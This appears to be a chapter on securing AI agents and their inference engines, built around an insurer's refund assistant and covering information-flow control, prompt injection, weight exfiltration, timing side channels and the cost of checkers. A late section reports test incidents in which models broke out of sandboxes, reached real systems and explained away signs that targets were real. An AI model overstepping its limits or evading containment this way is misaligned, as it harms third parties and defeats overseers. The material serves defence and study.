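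The insurer's refund program works because the customer has one open claim. If she has three, only her email identifies the right one. The program then uses a claim number from an untrusted source to look up the amount, which makes the amount untrusted too, so the refund policy blocks a legitimate £150 payment. The insurer could add an exception that lets an email choose among the sender's own claims, but someone has to think of it and judge that it is safe. In this case it is, since the worst outcome is a correct refund on a claim she did not mean.

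Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with enforcement on, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, both on the task with the replaced bill. When two of the models were tested with endorsement off, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed about a tenth fewer of the tasks. An auditor can find the endorsements in the program, but nothing prevents the planner from writing too many.

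CaMeL can also catch errors in a plan late, because it checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call. Earlier steps may already have taken effect by then. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. Before the insurer's assistant pays the refund, this check could show that a policy forbids the reply.

### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantees cover only the flows that the software tracks. FIDES tracks copying, so it can stop the agent from putting a private figure into a message to an outsider. It does not track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the insurer's assistant contacts an outside investigator only about claims over £10,000, the investigator learns something about the claim just by being contacted. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because preventing all such inferences would mean forbidding almost any visible action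 after the agent has read private data. They note that web browsers make the same compromise.

CaMeL is designed to track some of these inferences, but Garby and colleagues found cases it misses. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes", changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low, and later sends an email if the variable is still "yes". When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as private because the change depended on private data. When the balance is high, nothing changes the variable, so it keeps its public label and the email reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside its interpreter, and each blocked attempt can reveal another small fact. These gaps make CaMeL's protection weaker than its rules suggest, although they are harder to exploit because an attacker does not write the program.

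Randori's interpreter avoids these errors because Garby and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that data an observer may not read cannot affect what the observer sees, except by changing whether the program finishes. This guarantee holds only if the insurer labels its data correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated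 the whole request as coming from its user, wrote a plan that included the extra email and sent it.

Claude Code relies on a checking model to review delegated tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues instead gave each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This eliminated the remaining 0.2% of successful attacks in their tests. It also reduced the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

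## Isolating the inference engine

Permission filters and information-flow labels run outside the model and control what text reaches it and what happens to its output. An attacker who takes over the inference engine can read every context it processes and replace any reply, without having to trick the model with a crafted email. If the insurer runs its small email-reading model on its own machines, it has to protect that engine too. Under zero trust, it should design the surrounding system as if an attacker already controlled the engine.

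### What the engine holds

| Held by the engine | What an attacker could do with it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model, or swap in one with a backdoor | Read-only files with a checked signature, and a cap on outgoing data |
| Prompts and replies | Read customers' emails and claims, or change a refund | Deletion after each request, and no logs of their content |
| Cached intermediate results | Learn what other customers have sent | A separate cache for each customer |
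| Credentials | Query databases or make payments directly | Storage in a different process, with a new token for each request |
| Network routes | Attack other machines and send stolen data out | A block on every connection except the one to the controller |

The inference engine only turns one piece of text into another, so it needs the weights and the current prompt but not credentials or a route to the internet. When the working model generates a request to look up a claim, the engine can pass it to a controller, a separate program running under its own account. The controller obtains a short-lived token for the request, queries the claims database and returns the permitted fields. A hijacked engine could still request a claim, but it could not log in to the database.

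Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 emails a day and takes three days to discover an intruder in its engine. If the engine holds no credentials and deletes each context after replying, the intruder has seen about 6,000 emails and the claim fields that went with them. If the engine has a standing account for the claims database, the intruder could have copied all 400,000 claims in the first hour. Isolation does not stop the intruder from writing false proposals, so the payment system still needs its own limit on refunds.

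### Flaws in serving software

Companies have good reason to expect attackers to get into their inference engines. In 2025 Oligo Security, a software security company, described critical flaws in engines from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The flaws all had the same cause. The parts of each engine exchanged messages over a network in a format that can carry program code as well as data, so anyone who could reach the internal connection could run their own code on the server.

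The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's framework for its Llama models. It spread as programmers copied code between projects, and Oligo found files that had been copied, sometimes line for line. Sharma reports in the trade press that an attacker could have stolen models and customer data, and that Oligo found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet, some belonging to inference servers.

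Meta replaced the unsafe format after Oligo reported the flaw in September 2024. Sharma reports that vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server have also fixed it. Cyber Security News lists SGLang's fix as incomplete and rates the flaw there 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

The copying also undermines the precaution of running the two models on different inference engines. An insurer that ran its working model on vLLM and its checking model on SGLang, hoping that one break-in would not affect both, could have had the same flaw in each. Knight and Leveson's student programmers made some of the same mistakes while working separately, whereas this flaw spread through copied code.

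In August 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that together let an outsider without a login take control of the server. This exposed its models, the data passing through it and the replies it returned. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07. In early 2026 the vLLM project fixed another critical flaw, CVE-2026-22778, in servers that accept video. The insurer's engine processes only text, so it could have avoided this flaw by leaving video support switched off.

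Installing updates promptly would have closed most of these holes, but only after somebody had found them. Splitting the engine into separate processes limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. The process that receives and decodes requests has the most contact with outsiders, and it doesn't need to read the weight files or the memory that holds other customers' requests. If it runs under its own restricted account, an attacker who exploits a bug in the decoder can reach only what that account can reach. The processes should also authenticate one another's messages and exchange them in a format that can't contain code. If the engine trusts any message from its own network, that network is an implicit trust zone, which NIST tells designers to shrink.

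### Prompts that leak through response times

An attacker can sometimes learn about other people's prompts without breaking into anything. For each token it reads, a model computes numbers called keys and values, which the engine stores in a key-value cache for processing later tokens. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine can reuse the stored numbers for that text and start replying sooner.

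The time saved reveals whether the text was in the cache. Suppose the insurer offers its assistant as a live chat and the engine serves every customer from one cache. An attacker who knows roughly how the prompts are laid out could send guesses about a claim and time the replies. An unusually fast reply suggests that another customer's recent prompt began the same way. The guess has to match from the first word, so the method works best when most of the text is predictable and only a name or an amount is unknown.

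In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at 17 companies that sell access to models. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their customers. At least five companies made changes after the researchers reported their results. The audit showed that one customer could detect whether another had sent a given prompt, which is much less than recovering an unknown prompt.

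A separate cache for each customer closes the leak but makes the engine repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that full separation made users wait 50.4% longer for the first token on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The paper's system shares only text that it classifies as harmless, which reduced the extra delay to 11.7% and stopped 94% to 97% of timing attacks. It will sometimes misclassify sensitive text and share it.

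The insurer can make that decision with a fixed rule that shares the cached standing instructions among customers and separates everything after them. Suppose each prompt has 3,000 tokens of instructions followed by 500 tokens about the customer. If customers shared one cache, the engine would process only the last 500 tokens for a new customer, but with a separate cache for each, it would process all 3,500, or seven times as many. Under the fixed rule, it processes only 500, and an attacker learns only that other customers use the same assistant.

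Existing software doesn't always make this easy. vLLM lets an operator attach a secret value, called a salt, to each request, and reuses cached text only between requests with the same salt. The salt applies from the first block of text, so giving each customer a different salt also stops their requests from sharing cached instructions. For email, the insurer could use one salt for the whole company, which would stop other tenants of a rented server from reusing its cached text. Its customers can't time the engine, because replies wait in a queue for several minutes and that delay hides a difference of a fraction of a second.

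### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. An intruder with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in under three minutes. But a service that sends a million two-kilobyte replies a day needs to send out only two gigabytes. If the network limits outgoing traffic to that amount, copying the weights would take 100 days, even if the intruder used the whole allowance.

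Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. An intruder who controlled the engine could remove a limit set there, so something outside the engine has to enforce it. The intruder could also compress the weights before stealing them. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen would cut the time needed to copy them out to 25 days.

An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies by choosing among likely words according to a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that reruns the replies on a trusted machine, much as Token-DiFR does. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original and wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output. A theft that would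 otherwise take 25 days would then take over 13 years.

A cap on outgoing data is less useful to the insurer. Its 2,000 replies a day come to about four megabytes. If it has trained a small adapter of 50 megabytes on its own cases, an intruder sending data out at that rate could take the whole adapter within a fortnight. Customer records are smaller still, and the few hundred bytes that got out before AEGIS caught its test agents would fit under any workable cap. To protect records, the insurer has to restrict where data can go. If the engine's only connection leads to the controller, an intruder has to get stolen data into a reply that the controller will accept and send to somebody.

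### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to run models too large for its phones and laptops. *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) sets out five requirements that together make a fairly complete specification for an isolated engine.

1. **Stateless computation.** The server may use a person's data only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards, even in logs. Each server generates new encryption keys for its data storage whenever it restarts and never saves the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. The software also regularly restarts the processes that handle requests, in case some data has stayed in memory. The insurer has to keep records of refunds, but it can store them in the claims system and leave none in the engine.
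2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical measures must enforce the privacy promises, and those measures can't depend on outside components such as a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. A user's device encrypts the request for particular servers, so the load balancer handles data that it can't read. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and cannot load more while running.
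3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's own engineers must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. The servers have no remote login and no debugging tools. They can send out only log entries and measurements of types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. An engineer at the insurer who wants to see why one refund failed would have to reproduce the failure with invented data.
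4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker must not be able to single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system. An outside company relays the requests and hides the sender's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves the sender is entitled to the service without identifying her. An intruder who controls a few servers therefore can't steer a chosen victim's data to them.
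5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers must be able to check that the servers run the software Apple has published. Apple records every release in a public log that it can add to but not alter, and makes the software available for inspection. A user's device refuses to send data to a server unless attestation matches its software to an entry in the log.

Apple makes the phones, the server chips and the operating system, so it can enforce all five requirements end to end. The insurer can meet the first three on its own machines, though it would have to enforce the ban on privileged access against its own staff. It can't meet the fourth for a refund, because the assistant needs the claimant's identity, but it can still assign requests to servers at random. The fifth matters mainly when somebody else runs the engine, and checking it requires trusting the hardware's maker.

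Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips inside protected environments and discards a user's data when the session ends. It allows no remote login to the machines with the AI chips, and it sends requests through relays that other companies operate. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design between April and September 2025. It found that timing differences at a relay could be used to identify users under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk because so many people use the system at once. It also found weaknesses in the attestation software that could disable the service. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. Apple's and Google's designs both protect customers far better from a rogue engineer or an intruder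 than from the provider itself.

### Tests in which models reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that models under test had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and two of the three reported actual break-ins. Each test was a cybersecurity exercise in which the model's task was to break into something, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The incidents show how isolation holds up when the software inside it is capable and keeps trying, but because of these conditions they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misbehaves.

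OpenAI's test environments had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the environments could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and could fetch files from outside. Many of the tests used the same Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as read them, so agents in separate tests could leave each other messages. The agents then used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to gain administrator rights and a route to the internet.

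On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and by the next day it had removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the known flaws. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a rebuilt Artifactory, using a different flaw. The repairs had blocked particular flaws but left the tests connected to a service that could reach the internet.

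The agents could also gain access to systems outside OpenAI's network. Users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, had left working login tokens in public places, including 14 in one dataset. Hugging Face's servers for processing datasets also held credentials for its production systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of those servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

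OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment. It is restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations and putting high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to change those controls. The insurer likewise needs to know what its controller, package store and logging service can reach, because an engine connected to any of them may be able to use their connections.

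OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. All four took place in tests built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so the models didn't need to break out of the test environment. None of the instructions stated which systems were off limits. The organisations that the models reached also had weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords and services that required no login.

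Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it partly withdrew that assessment after finding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that a properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents. Designers can check a closed network more easily than a model's judgement, but models with better judgement would have done less harm when the network turned out to be open.

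Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules its outside testers now follow. By default, tests run without internet access and can connect only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the test environment, and someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic had already been reducing how many accounts have standing access to weights and customer data, and blocking all outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default. Those measures did not cover the testing partner's machines. An insurer that hires a contractor to test its assistant could leave the same gap.

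The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. This is not a reliable rate, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

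Agents in AISI's sandbox had access to the whole internet when they should have had access only to the few download sites the task needed. None of them tried to escape the sandbox. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It is now adding to its cybersecurity tests the detailed network controls that its other tests already had, and it will require a reason for any internet access.

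Monitoring limited the damage but came late. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of an alert about unusual outgoing traffic, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models had entered did not know until Anthropic told them.

Both companies have since tested whether their checking models would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the case involving Mythos 5 because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic withholds the agent's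 prose from auto mode's checker to avoid this kind of error. The companies tested their own products and knew what had happened, so the results probably overstate how well the checkers work.

Several of the incidents began with a task that the model could not complete as intended. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. An ordinary assistant has the same problem whenever a database is down. The insurer's controller should end such a request and notify a claims handler, instead of letting the model look for another way to get the data.

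Newer models take such opportunities less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use. Even if the 3.1% rate holds, an agent that met 1,000 such opportunities would take about 31 of them. The insurer can remove this risk to its databases and payment system by keeping the credentials for both out of the engine's reach.

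## What checking and restriction cost, and how they conflict

Even if the engine has no access to credentials, the insurer must still decide what the checking model may read. To judge a refund, the checker needs the claim and perhaps the email, which the insurer has worked to filter, isolate and delete. Anything the checker receives can also leak from it.

### A second holder of the same data

If an engine deletes each context, an intruder in it sees about 2,000 emails for every day he stays. If the insurer keeps a 30-day log so that its checker can look for patterns, an intruder who reaches the log gets 60,000 emails at once. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that laws such as the European Union's GDPR require a company to protect, and eventually delete, the personal data in each copy. But an insurer that stores nothing can't find out later why its assistant paid somebody £1,500.

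Giving a checker more data can improve its checks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews proposed code changes at OpenAI. When it could search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. Auto mode's checker did worse with extra text, but that text came from the agent and from outsiders, while the code reviewer gathered its own evidence.

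### The dispute over 30-day logs

This conflict became a commercial dispute in 2026. In June, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days. Many business customers had relied on zero data retention, where the provider deletes each request after answering it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) quotes an adviser who says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. It also reports that some companies are considering running open models on their own machines, which takes more expertise and may mean giving up the most capable models.

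Anthropic had a good technical reason: a check that keeps no record of past requests cannot connect them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an attack on about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an attack may look harmless on its own.

Both companies have since moved towards leaving the log with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps conversations in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's staff. The system entered public beta in November 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in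 which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

Putting the checker inside the same boundary as the data is a compromise. The insurer avoids giving another company's staff access, but it still has a large log to protect, and the provider's software still reads that log. The insurer also pays for the storage and needs trained people to investigate alerts. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or replies, so an investigator has to check the log to find out what happened. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about such systems, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. For example, if OpenAI suspends an account because of an alert, its staff can't read the conversation to see whether the alert was wrong unless the customer shares it.

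### Redacted views, action-only checks and short retention

The insurer could instead remove personal details before the checker reads anything. Studies disagree about how much this lowers quality. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judging model chose the answers to unredacted prompts 75% to 80% of the time, in samples of 20 to 50 prompts. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts scored about as well as the originals on the tasks tested. The two measures differ, since a judge can consistently choose one answer even when it is only slightly better.

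The choice of replacement also affects how much of their meaning answers keep. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared blank placeholders with realistic substitutes, such as an invented name for each real one, on 1,123 queries. By an automatic measure of text similarity, answers kept 94.9% of their meaning with substitutes and 81.6% with placeholders.

All three studies measured answer quality, not how many dangerous outputs a checker misses. For a checker, consistent replacement of names probably matters most. For example, the assistant's reply might mention a driver called Alan Smith when the claim belongs to Anna Smith. The checker can't detect this leak if the software replaces both names with "[NAME]", but it can if each name is replaced with a different invented one. The redaction software must still read everything, so the insurer has to protect that program instead.

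A checker could also see only the proposed actions, which removes most of the private text and most of the attacker's text. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that a checker that approves actions one at a time can't detect when several permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. At the insurer, one action might change a customer's bank details, and another, a week later, might pay a refund to the new account. The checker would need a history of actions to connect the two.

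Short retention limits how much a thief can take but shortens that history. If the attacker with sixty emails sends one a day, a seven-day log never holds more than seven of them. The insurer could keep the text for a week and a record of each action's customer number, amount and verdict for a year. It could then count how often an attacker was refused over several months, but it couldn't reread an email more than a week old to decide whether a refusal was right.

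Ordinary activity logs can accidentally undo limits on data access. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, notes that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, includes the text of prompts in the activity records it sends to a company's security system, unless an administrator changes the setting. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, advises companies to have any argument about including prompts before they turn the records on.

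### Forty false alarms for each dangerous action

A checker with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the checker misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, which are auto mode's published error rates. In 10,000 actions, it will catch 0.83 dangerous ones on average and block about 40 harmless ones (9,999 × 0.004), or about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action it catches.

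The general formula, where b is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, is

P(dangerous, given a block) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

In this case, 2% of the checker's blocks would be right. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, 68% would be. The insurer therefore can't use an error rate from someone else's test to judge how far to trust an alarm unless it also knows how common attacks are in its own email.

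By the same formula, lowering the false-positive rate would reduce the number of false alarms per real one more than catching more dangerous actions would. If the checker caught every dangerous action, the insurer would still have 40 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 12. Trębacz and colleagues accepted more misses from their code reviewer in exchange for fewer wrong comments, because people stop using a noisy tool. Their reviewer only advises programmers, though, and an insurer that loses money on each miss might choose differently.

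High block counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". That figure doesn't show how many blocks caught danger and how many interrupted harmless work.

### Retrying instead of stopping

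The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 55% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If every block ended the session, false alarms would cut short more than half of such sessions.

Anthropic argues that retries make false positives tolerable. If the agent can try another way after each refusal, false positives cause an average of only 0.8 retries per session.

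Suppose a claims handler at the insurer spends four minutes on each alarm, at £30 an hour. Forty false alarms then cost £80. If the assistant tries again instead, at a penny a time, the same forty alarms cost 40p.

But a retry also gives a hijacked assistant another chance to get past the checker. Retries suit badly worded replies, which the assistant can rewrite, but not refunds, because the claim and the amount stay the same however the assistant phrases the request. If the checker refuses a £1,500 refund and then accepts it after a change of wording, the new wording has probably caused the checker to make a mistake. A refused refund should therefore go to a handler.

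### A rule, a model or a person

The last check before an action can be a fixed rule, a model or a person. A rule is the cheapest, needs the least data and gives the same answer every time. In *Parallax* (2026), a system with several layers of checks, the fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, though with so few cases they could still wrongly block about 6% in general. With a model classifier applied to every kind of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks because it was trained to recognise injected text rather than to judge actions. However, a rule can't tell whether a reply makes a promise that the policy doesn't cover.

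A model can read for meaning and doesn't get tired, whereas people do get tired and approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not itself a failure. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests people think harder about a few substantial questions than about many small ones.

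Permission prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. In one of those 31, the user had to decide whether to allow a set-up script without being shown what it did.

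### The study with 1,053 testers

Before it made auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

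The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

We can also work out from Anthropic's figures how much a person would add to the checker. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have let 110 through, but it would also have meant asking somebody about every action.

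The study's testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless approval couldn't harm their own work. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side on these prompts, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Most importantly, the comparison is with people clicking through prompts, and Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

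Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and worries most about prompt injection. His example is a project with instructions to fetch some files with a certain package before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the package steals the user's data. He would rather find a way to run agents without access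 to data or tools that could do harm.

### People who see fewer prompts

People did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts were fewer and clearer than in Anthropic's study, but the people and the actions also differed, so the two results don't show which difference helped.

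For a second group, a model filtered the actions first and flagged all seven overreaching ones for human review. People still approved 46% of them, including a $25 airport lounge pass and a look at the user's bank transactions, so the process stopped only about half of the overreach. Some approvals may reflect what people wanted, since most were happy for the assistant to phone the airport unasked. That wouldn't justify approvals by an insurer's handlers, whose decisions affect other people's money and records.

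Sending more actions to a human reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. On 125 mostly difficult coding actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. An attacker can exploit this by burying one malicious request among harmless ones.

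As Turan says, the shape of that result follows from the assumed fatigue. Results from Anthropic's testers support the assumption that vigilance falls, but the testers began at 17%, far from perfect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. If the insurer's checker handled 2,000 actions a day, it would raise about eight false alarms, few enough for one handler to examine properly.

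### The expected cost of a check

The insurer can compare checks by adding up what each costs per action:

expected cost = b × m × H + (1 − b) × f × A + D + K

As before, b is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. H is the harm from one dangerous action, A the cost of one false alarm, D the cost of delay, and K the cost of computing or of a person's time. With no check, the expected cost per action is b × H.

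The result depends heavily on b. Turan assigned 50 penalty points to letting a forbidden action through and one to interrupting a safe action, and found that the policy with the fewest points sent almost everything to a person. But two-thirds of his test actions needed approval or blocking. If 1 action in 10,000 were forbidden and the rest safe, having no check would incur 50 points per 10,000 actions, while reviewing everything would incur about 10,000.

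For the insurer's three main actions, suppose that each 10,000 include the following:

- **Reading a record:** one attempt to read a stranger's claim, which would cost £500 in complaints and notifications.
- **Drafting a reply:** 20 harmful replies at £200 each. A draft does no harm until somebody sends it, so the check runs just before sending.
- **Paying a refund:** six inflated requests for £1,500 and four false claims for a plausible £150.

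The checking model misses 17% of the actions it should block, wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, and costs half a penny per check. Each false alarm costs a penny for a read or reply, which the assistant can retry, and £2 for a refund, which goes to a handler. The fixed rule wrongly blocks 0.1% of actions, at £2 each. It misses 1% of forbidden reads because of wrong labels, catches a fifth of harmful replies by looking for unknown links and other customers' claim numbers, and stops every refund larger than the customer paid. Review by a person costs £1.20 per action, which covers £1 for two minutes' pay and 20p for the customer's wait.

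| Cost per 10,000 actions | No check | Fixed rule | Checking model | Rule, then model | Person on every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | £500 | £25 | £135 | £71 | over £12,000 |
| Drafting a reply | £4,000 | £3,220 | £730 | £614 | over £12,000 |
| Paying a refund | £9,600 | £620 | £1,762 | £252 | over £12,000 |

The permission filter is enough for reads. It leaves only £5 of expected harm, so a checking model that costs £50 to run would cost more than it could save. The model would also need to receive every record. If the insurer logged 10,000 of them, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak and a cost of £10 per record to notify customers, the check would add another £100 in expected costs.

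Replies need the model, because the rule misses most of what can go wrong. An extra £100 for a log would not change that.

Refunds benefit from using both the rule and the model, provided the model catches false claims that the rule can't. The rule leaves £600 of harm, and adding the model costs £130 in computing and false alarms, so the model has to catch at least 22% of the plausible false claims to be worth adding. If its errors are so correlated with the rule's that it catches none of these claims, the pair costs £750, which is more than the rule alone.

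Having a person review every action costs more than all the harm it could prevent, but reviewing large payments may be worthwhile. Suppose 1 in 1,000 settlements of £15,000 is fraudulent, so the expected loss is £15 per settlement. A ten-minute review by a handler costs £5, so it is worthwhile only if the handler catches more than a third of the frauds. A handler would manage that if they were as attentive as Yan's participants, but not if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

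Only the model's error rates were measured, and those measurements come from coding agents. The insurer would need its own figures, and it can't treat b as fixed, because an attacker who finds a gap will send more requests through it. A daily limit on total refunds would limit the losses from such a gap.

### When removing a permission is cheaper

A second checker can catch only some of the attacks the first one misses, while removing a permission stops every attack that needs it. Suppose the assistant can change customers' bank details, one email in 10,000 tries to misuse this, and each success costs £5,000. A checker that misses 17% of these attempts leaves £850 of expected harm per 10,000 emails. Adding a second checker that catches half of the missed attempts reduces the expected harm to £425 but costs £50 to run, for a total of £475.

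Suppose the insurer removes the permission and a handler makes the changes instead. If 20 emails in 10,000 ask for a change and each takes five minutes, this costs £50. The second checker is the better choice only if more than 190 emails in 10,000 ask for a change. This assumes the handler confirms each change with the customer, for instance by phone, because an attacker can fool the handler too.

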